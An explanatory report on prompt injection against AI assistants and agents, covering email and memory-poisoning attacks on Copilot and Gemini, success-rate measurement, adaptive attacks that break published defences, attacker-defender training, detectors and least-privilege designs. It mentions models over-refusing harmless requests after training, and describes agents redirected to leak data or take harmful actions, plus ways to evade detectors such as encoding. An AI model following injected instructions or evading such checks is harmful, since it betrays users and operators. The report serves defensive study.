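ReLeak, a set of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, came from the team behind EchoLeak, now at the network security company Cato Networks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three separate attack chains, each starting with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the user makes an ordinary request. In one chain, the user's browser loads an image whose address contains the stolen data, and the request reaches the attacker through Bing (Nexo Causal, *ReLeak*, 2026). Microsoft's documentation said its code environment blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on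 Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

More than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an outsider could still get instructions into Copilot by sending an email, and the researchers found three new ways to get the data out. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made". This fits Willison's point about fixes that close one channel at a time, though it can't show how many other attempts Microsoft's defences stopped.

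### Stored memory

Many assistants store notes about a user, such as a preferred language or a current project. The software saves these notes outside the model and adds them to the input of later conversations. If an attacker gets an instruction saved as a note, the model receives it again in each later conversation. This is usually called memory poisoning.

An attacker can plant text in an assistant's memory. Greshake and colleagues showed this in a mock application in 2023, and Varonis demonstrated it on a live product, Copilot, as part of CoSnitch. Varonis hid instructions in a web page and had a user ask Copilot to summarise it. Copilot saved the attacker's text to its memory and returned a normal-looking summary. Changing the password or logging out of every device did not remove the saved text, because it was stored with the account. The user had to find it in the memory settings and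 delete it.

Researchers at SafeBreach, another security company, poisoned Gemini's memory through notifications from messaging apps. Google had added a check that a user's "yes" answered the question Gemini had just asked. In one version of the attack, Gemini asked for permission in Chinese and then asked a harmless question in English. The user's answer to the English question passed the check as permission for the Chinese request. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack, Researchers Find* (2026) reports that the poisoned memory then applied on every device linked to the victim's Google account. SafeBreach reported this demonstration to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that it had mitigated the problem.

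Memory also weakens the protection of keeping the three conditions apart. An assistant might read a hostile web page on Monday, in a conversation with nothing worth stealing, and open the user's bank statements on Thursday. If it saved the attacker's instruction on Monday, the untrusted content is also in Thursday's input. An operator who checks each conversation separately would miss the connection.

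### Why the victim may notice nothing

In most of these attacks, the victim never sees the injected text, which is in an unread email or a part of a web page that the browser does not display. The assistant then gives a plausible answer to the victim's question, and many chat applications do not show each tool call. With CoSnitch, the attack finished even if the victim closed the tab as soon as the page loaded.

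An organisation's security software may not detect the leak either. According to Varonis, when Copilot sends data out in a web address, the request looks like any other request Copilot makes for a web page. Encoding the data first helps it get past filters that search for passwords. In Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on Copilot that Microsoft has also fixed, the first prompt only told the assistant to collect further instructions from the attacker's server. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that inspecting that prompt would therefore not reveal what the attacker took.

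A confirmation request gives users a chance to notice a problem only if the product shows the request and they understand it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a related weakness in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake a click and start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, including tasks that read the user's email and documents. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, the task ran silently. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, presented it as research, not as an attack it had seen in use.

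The lack of visible signs also makes it harder to trust a claim that nobody has exploited a flaw. Microsoft's finding on EchoLeak carries some weight because the company runs Copilot on its own servers and can search its records for a known attack pattern. Varonis and Cato say they know of no exploitation, but they can see less than Microsoft can, and a careful thief could easily have escaped their notice.

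## How often prompt injection succeeds

The attacks on Copilot and Grok show that prompt injection can work on a real product, but not how often it succeeds. Researchers have measured success rates in simulated settings, with results from almost zero to almost 100%, sometimes for the same model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which compares the company's first open-weight model with its competitors, reports a success rate of 0.1% against the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Kurakin and colleagues, writing the same month, successfully attacked GLM-5.3 in 99 of 100 scenarios. Both figures can be right because the two teams measured different things.

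### What a success rate measures

Testers start with a scenario that combines a user's task, an attacker's goal and a place for the injected text. For the retailer, the user might ask for a summary of the kettle reviews, the attacker might want the buyer's address sent to an outsider, and the injected text would go in one of the reviews. The tester runs the agent and checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

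The attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker tries 100 texts in each of ten scenarios, and two work in each of three scenarios but none work in the other seven, the rate is 0.6% per attempt and 30% per scenario. The same gap appeared when the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Reflection AI's model, Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios a persistent search could find one that did.

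A success rate per scenario means little without the number of tries, since more tries can only raise it. A success rate per attempt depends on the attackers' skill, and many clumsy attempts will lower it without making the model safer.

Success rates also depend on whether the attack is fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, every model gets the same prewritten text, so a low rate may only mean that the model is familiar with such texts. An adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and revises the text.

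Attackers also differ in what they can see. Some tests give them the model's weights or token probabilities, while others give them only its output. Attackers who see only text still benefit from seeing more of it. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacking model read the target's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attack fell from 73% to 61%.

Commercial products also have defences outside the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* describes separate models that detect malicious instructions, plus safeguards in the surrounding system. Many tests measure the model without such defences.

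### Fixed benchmarks

The most widely used benchmark is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office suite, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 scenarios. The current version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to check, for example, whether the agent sent a particular email. The designers chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

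In a 2024 study, the best fixed attack succeeded in 47.7% of scenarios against GPT-4o when it used the correct names of the user and the model. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. The attack succeeded in 92% of the chat-service scenarios, but in the travel scenarios it never got the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out personal information.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried. This still makes it hard to compare models. Reflection AI measured an attack success rate of only 1.2% against Nemotron 3 Ultra, but notes that the model completes few tasks even when nobody attacks it.

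Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack but fails against others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, soon reported an example in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models of its time. Its staff worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on other office tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

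By the second half of 2025, fixed attacks had largely stopped working on the leading models. Reflection AI's results from late 2026 come from testing one fixed message in 949 scenarios based on AgentDojo. The message never succeeded against Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and succeeded once (0.1%) against GLM-5.3, but it succeeded in 32.5% of scenarios against GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. A fixed test can therefore still identify a weak model, but it can't show which strong model would best withstand a determined attacker.

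### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

For most of the injection defences, the researchers used an automated search. One language model proposed several injections, and the software ran each against the defended agent. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the first model used the scores and the agent's responses to write better versions. For two of the defences, they instead trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success.

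| Defence against prompt injection | Approach | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the input with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
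| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

The percentages are shares of scenarios, mostly from a set of 80 taken from AgentDojo. StruQ and Data Sentinel faced different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The contrast with fixed attacks is clearer, because AgentDojo's own attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

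More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated test can therefore miss attacks that people would find.

Most of the contestants' individual attempts failed, however. In the one scenario used to test it, the MELON defence reduced the success rate per attempt from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, but made no clear difference for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort (1.9% without MELON, 2.4% with it). Contestants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON, so a defence may force attackers to make many more attempts and still count as broken.

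Nasr and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard that is. They allowed large computing budgets and gave the search each filter's confidence scores. Their results are strong evidence against the original claims of near-zero risk, but the retailer can't use them to tell how long a filter would hold off a casual attacker. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attempts.

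### The public competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised gives a better idea of how often a single attempt works. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once. Participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. With hundreds of people trying, a 17-fold difference in success per attempt became a less than threefold difference in the number of scenarios broken.

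Robustness depended more on the developer than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attempts against Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Success rates also varied by type of agent, at 4.8% against agents that called tools, 3.1% against those that operated a computer through screenshots and 2.5% against coding agents.

Attacks that worked on a robust model also tended to work on weaker ones. The organisers reran a sample of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who gets past Opus can probably reuse the same attack on many other models.

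The success rates partly reflect who took part. Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. However, most models faced a similar number of attackers, and the organisers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

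### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, the chance that all 100 fail is about 0.01%, so at least one success is nearly certain. An attacker would need about 139 attempts at the lower rate, or eight at the higher one, for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

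Attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much harder than others. In 24 of the competition's 37 scenarios, no attack on Opus succeeded. If attackers had spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, Opus's average success rate of 0.5% per attempt would mean a rate of about 1.4% in the other 13. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would then be 76% in each of those 13 scenarios and zero in the rest. That averages 27% across all 37, compared with 39% if every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance.

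CAISI's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet show a similar effect. Across five attacker goals, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times. Repeating an attack evidently helps much less when the same cause makes it fail each time.

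Attackers change their approach after a failure, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. They can also reuse an attack once it works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An attack that took hundreds of attempts to find may therefore work again within one or two tries.

### Teams of attacking agents

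Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated this kind of learning. The goals in their 100 scenarios were harmless, unrelated tool calls, like the blood-pressure readings. An attack counted as a success only if the target model's next turn called the right tool with essentially the right values, so recording the wrong heart rate would have been a failure.

The attacker consisted of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each team began with a different strategy from a list the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model. Each agent wrote an injection, tested it on the target, read the response and tried again, up to 20 times. The agents therefore had a combined limit of 320 tries per scenario, and the search stopped at the first success. They could also post notes for one another and look up the best attempts so far.

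With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the targets resisted in the following shares of scenarios:

| Target model | Resisted the first 150 tries | Resisted all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, and Reflection AI's fixed message had almost never worked on them. The ranking calls for some caution because Google DeepMind was comparing its own models with competitors'. But the initial strategies came from attacks on Gemini, so if anything they should have worked better on Google's models.

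The results depended heavily on the attacking model. When Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 tries in every scenario. A tester with only those attackers might have concluded that Argon was secure. The stronger attacker focused sooner on promising approaches and was better at writing injections that didn't look suspicious.

The attacking agents also did better when they could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list of strategies. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when the list stayed empty, but in only 5% when the software added a strategy after each new kind of success.

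These results seem to conflict with the models' record against human attackers. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks transferred from the same arena now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

The transferred attacks are fixed texts that people wrote to beat other models. Developers have also received data from the competition, so they may have trained their newer models on similar attacks. The agents wrote new injections for the model they were attacking and kept revising them, and the agents' goals didn't look dangerous.

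The number of tries also explains much of the gap. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 0.13% per try would break 34% of scenarios within 320 tries, which is roughly what happened to Gemini 4 Argon.

### How far the figures apply to real products

These tests probably overstate the danger. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew which tool call they needed to cause. An attacker posting a kettle review doesn't know what a future customer will ask. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The organisers also switched off reasoning for most models to make the comparison fair, although reasoning may help models resist attacks. In the reruns, 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

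The missing outer defences may matter more. Kurakin and colleagues switched them off for all the Gemini models in their main experiments. In a small separate test, they left the defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attacks succeeded in six (7.5%), compared with 99% against the same model in the main experiment. But the smaller test also allowed only 25 tries and used a weaker attacking model and openly malicious goals, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the outer defences.

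The operator of a live service can also respond to an attack in progress. An attacker who posted 320 strange reviews of one kettle would probably attract attention, and the retailer could delete the reviews and close the account.

Attackers can test injections before sending one to the victim. Anyone can open an account with a public assistant, plant injections in their own documents or emails, and revise them until one works. The victim's system then receives only the version that worked. Attackers can learn about the agent's tools in the same way, or from a leaked system prompt.

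The tests also leave out some of what real attackers can do. The competition gave participants one turn and one place to put their text, so it didn't measure attacks that build up over several messages. Participants were competing for a share of $40,000, while a criminal might gain more from a single company's customer records. Models used to carry out attacks, such as GPT-Red, are also improving.

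Even a low success rate can cause frequent failures in a large service. If an assistant read 1,000 hostile emails a day and each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, about five would succeed every day. At the same rate, a personal assistant that read one such email a month would have about a 6% chance of being redirected in a year.

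## Training and filtering against prompt injection

Developers mainly try to lower the success rate of each injection attempt by training the model to disregard instructions from untrusted sources and by adding separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system prompt above the user's message and the user's message above tool results. The model should still follow some lower-ranked instructions, such as a customer's request that the retailer's assistant reply in Spanish, because a model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be useless.

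The training examples cover both compatible and conflicting instructions. To make a compatible example, the researchers split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. The correct answer is the model's response to the original, undivided request. In most conflicting examples, the correct answer is what the model would have written if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If the model cannot proceed without that instruction, the correct answer is a refusal.

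For indirect injection, the team trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it when the target model was confused. The target model then learned to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. This makes the examples easy to produce, but it leaves out cases where the user wants the assistant to follow such instructions, as when a customer asks it to follow the steps in an email about returning a product.

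The trained model was much better at protecting its system prompt. It also resisted jailbreaks better, although its training data contained none. But it refused some harmless requests, and a model that refuses too much can still easily score well on a test that includes only attacks.

OpenAI's later training set tries to close off that shortcut. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule about sets of acceptable answers. Let B₀ be all possible answers and Cᵢ the answers that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the highest:

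Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the retailer's system prompt forbids revealing a discount code. If a user asks for a reply in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so the acceptable answers are those in Spanish that leave out the code. A request for the code conflicts with the rule, so the acceptable answers are still all those that leave it out.

Each training task pairs a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a short program that checks the reply. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it within a fixed budget. The model being trained is rewarded when the program finds that its reply obeys the rule. In some tasks, the instructions give a password but state that it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to repeat it. When the researchers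 left these tasks out, the model's average helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

They then paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after this training. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assigned tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. The success rate for individual attempts fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a comparison of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%.

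All of this depends on the surrounding software labelling each text with the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to any text with a privileged label. If the retailer's software pasted a stranger's review into a message marked as the user's, the training would help the attacker.

### Marking data: StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler scheme with only two ranks, instruction and data, separated by reserved tokens that only the application's own software can insert. The software deletes copies of these tokens from the data repeatedly until none remain, because deleting one can join the text on either side of it into another.

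The team then trains the model on ordinary examples, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. Half of the examples stay as they are. In about a quarter, the data ends with an instruction taken from a different example. In the rest, a fake answer and imitation markers come before the added instruction. The correct answer stays the same in every case, so if the instruction is to summarise a kettle review, and the review ends with a request for the capital of France, the model should produce only the summary.

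In tests on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, with little or no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Automated searches for attacks succeeded much more often, and one that used the model's weights still worked on 58% of examples with Llama and 56% with Mistral.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this weakness to the training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but gives the model no example of a wrong one, and a language model has an enormous number of possible outputs. SecAlign therefore trains on triples: an input x that contains an injection, the answer y⁺ to the real instruction, and the answer y⁻ to the injected one. It minimises

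−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, compared with the frozen copy. The injected instruction comes from another training example, whose stored answer serves as y⁻, so nobody has to write the bad answers by hand.

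The table gives the highest success rate that any of three automated searches reached, as a share of 208 examples.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) changes the training method in two ways. It varies where the injection appears in the data, and it has the original model write both answers so that training changes less of the model's other behaviour.

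The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues nevertheless succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96% of scenarios. The searches in the SecAlign tests mostly produced unreadable strings and only had to make the model begin its reply with a certain word, whereas Nasr's team attacked tool-using agents and had a language model write and revise the injections. Resistance to the first kind of attack seems to be weak evidence of resistance to the second.

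### GPT-Red: training an attacker and a defender together

A fixed set of attacks goes stale as the model learns to resist it. OpenAI's answer, which it described in July 2026, is to keep training the attacker as well. One round of GPT-Red's training works like this:

1. The software picks a task, such as searching the web for a report, and one of several defending models.
2. It chooses an insertion point and a goal for the attacker, such as sending an API key to an outside server. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It can't touch the system prompt, the user's request or the tools themselves.
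3. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. It drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did, and revises.
4. When the attacker submits its final version, automatic checks reject anything that breaks the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
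6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Both models' weights are updated, and the next round begins.

An unfinished task doesn't count as a success, so the reward discourages defenders from stopping whenever something looks suspicious. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new attacks.

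OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent main model. GPT-Red could also attack a system outside its training. After practising on a simulation, it got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and cancel another customer's order. The injected message was written to look as if it came from a trusted administrator.

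OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in settings like those of the 2025 public competition | Below 4% of attempts succeed |
| Replay of human attacks from that competition | None succeed, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole field of work left out of training | Defender succeeds in just over 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the set |

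The replay is the weakest evidence because it uses fixed attacks on older models. The last row reports a harder test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also kept all agentic coding tasks out of the training. On the worst of these sets, GPT-5.6 still failed nearly half the time, although grading errors account for some of those failures.

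The 4% is an average over attempts, measured with OpenAI's outer safeguards switched off. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker would need 17 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and this test, so a different kind of attacker might do better. According to the paper, GPT-Red has had less training on attacks through images or over several turns. The results are good evidence that this training makes attacks harder to find, but not that it has removed the weakness.

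### Why more attacks can make worse training data

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that training against many defenders helped, because an attack that beat one often failed against another. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lack of variety in attacks can spoil a model's training.

Researchers ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 47.5% of the tasks,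 and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

Their explanation is that a generator rewarded for success finds one trick that works and keeps using it. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a generator can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) advises customers to ask vendors who mention thousands of successful attacks how many were really the same one.

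The test is small, however, and the two percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. The researchers also chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the untrained model, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than typical use. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection did worse in two of those three comparisons and better in the third, but by only one or two tasks each time. In the main comparison, the copy that resisted better also completed fewer ordinary tasks (55% against 61%), which may explain part of its advantage.

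The same team built PIPETTE to reward variety of method. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and the software condenses these descriptions into 32 recurring strategies. A grader then scores from 0 to 1 how fully the known strategies explain a new injection. Calling that score E, the extra reward is

(1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − E)

A reworded copy of an old trick receives almost no reward. When the same training method used data from this generator, the worst result on the 40 tasks fell to 20%. That fits the lack-of-variety explanation but doesn't prove it, because PIPETTE's collection was also the largest of the three. He and colleagues say they have not shown that lack of variety is the only cause.

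In the full system, the model also learns to check, before acting, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Attackers with about 250 tries per task then succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks on each of three models. Before PIPETTE, the same attackers succeeded in 92.5% of the tasks on one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, even though it already had instruction-hierarchy training. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker would probably do better.

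### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that checks text for attacks. An input detector checks text such as a review or an email before the main model reads it. An output detector checks the model's reply or next tool call. Detectors are attractive to a company that rents its model because they don't require retraining it.

He and colleagues compared three input detectors on Qwen3-4B, using five fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace tests described earlier:

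| Defence | Attack succeeds | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training, no detector) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The detectors block attacks, but when they find something suspicious they discard the whole tool result, including the parts the user needs. If one kettle review contains an injection, the customer may lose all the reviews that came with it. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use this to disable the service.

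Detection also depends on how an attack is worded. PromptGuard stopped every attack in the set that told the model to ignore its previous instructions, but 31% of the attacks that imitated tool definitions still succeeded.

A detector can also raise false alarms. With PromptGuard on, the small Llama model completed 32% of ordinary tasks instead of 40%, and false alarms are a likely reason. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer's assistant reads 100,000 texts a day, of which ten are hostile, and a detector catches nine of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 will be real. Staff will soon stop checking the alerts. If the retailer makes the detector less sensitive to avoid this, more attacks will get through.

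Encoded text can pass a detector because the forbidden content appears only after decoding. In one attack from OpenAI's training experiments, the system prompt banned a word, and the attacker sent a small program that built the word from character codes. A check for conflicts will find none if it runs before the program's output is known. The encrypted web page that redirected Grok exploited the same weakness. An operator can partly address it by checking again after every decoding step, but an agent that can run code can transform text in an unlimited number of ways.

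Encoding also becomes more useful to attackers as models improve. StruQ found that its strongest handwritten attack failed completely when rewritten in Base64, even against undefended models, probably because models of that size couldn't decode it. Current models can decode Base64, but a detector that uses little compute may not be able to.

An output detector avoids some of this because it checks what the model is about to do. Guo and colleagues had a second copy of their trained model read the whole conversation and judge whether the reply respected the ranking of roles. This cut the human attackers' success from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%. It also slowed an automated attacker that was learning from its failures. For an agent, the check has to happen before the software carries out a tool call, because an email can't be recalled after it is sent.

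### Can training or filtering ever be enough?

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that training on attacks made Gemini harder to redirect without noticeably harming its other abilities. But they consider such training insufficient by itself, because a developer can't list every possible attack, and mathematical guarantees about a model's worst behaviour exist only for small models in toy settings. They also note that researchers generally think training alone can't fully solve the problem, based on earlier work on inputs that fool image classifiers and other models.

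Detectors also have difficulty with instructions that look legitimate. For example, a courier's note might ask the assistant to send the customer's new address to a depot. The note may come from the real courier, or from a thief who has copied the courier's wording exactly. A detector that is given only the note has to classify it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Better training doesn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

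More context can help, such as the customer's request or the delivery record, provided the attacker can't forge that too. The argument therefore limits only what anyone can conclude from the text alone. It doesn't rule out a system that verifies who sent the note, or one that never uses a note to decide where to send an address. It also doesn't establish how often such cases arise. Many injections contain requests that no honest courier would make, and a well-trained model can learn to disregard those.

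OpenAI reached a similar position about browser agents, which may read hostile text on almost any page. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found. When a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read a malicious email in the user's inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

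OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. The company has a commercial interest in people trusting its browser, which makes the admission more credible. GPT-5.6 later achieved much better results than earlier models, but the GPT-Red paper still describes robustness as far from solved. OpenAI recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account, which limits what an attacker can take if the model fails to resist.

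## Limiting what a redirected model can do

An agent that is logged out of the user's bank can't move money from the account, even if an attacker has redirected the agent completely. Several designs extend this idea, using ordinary software to limit the damage on the assumption that some injection will eventually work. They start from least privilege, the 1970s principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

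Limiting what an assistant can do is difficult because its job changes with every request. Emailing a customer's details may be the assigned task in one conversation and data theft in the next. The assistant also often has to read untrusted text before it acts.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent around the rule that once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

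| Pattern | How it works | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions | The results of an action never return to the model |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Untrusted text can't add a tool call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document, and a later step combines the answers | The models that read documents can't use tools or pass free text to a model that can |
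| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | The planner never sees the text, and the reader has no tools |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The data can't change the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | The message can't influence the final answer |

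One example is an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no, a hostile file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice.

Planning in advance gives weaker protection. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan fixes the recipient before the agent opens the calendar. An injection in a calendar entry can still change the email's contents, but not its recipient.

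### CaMeL on one request

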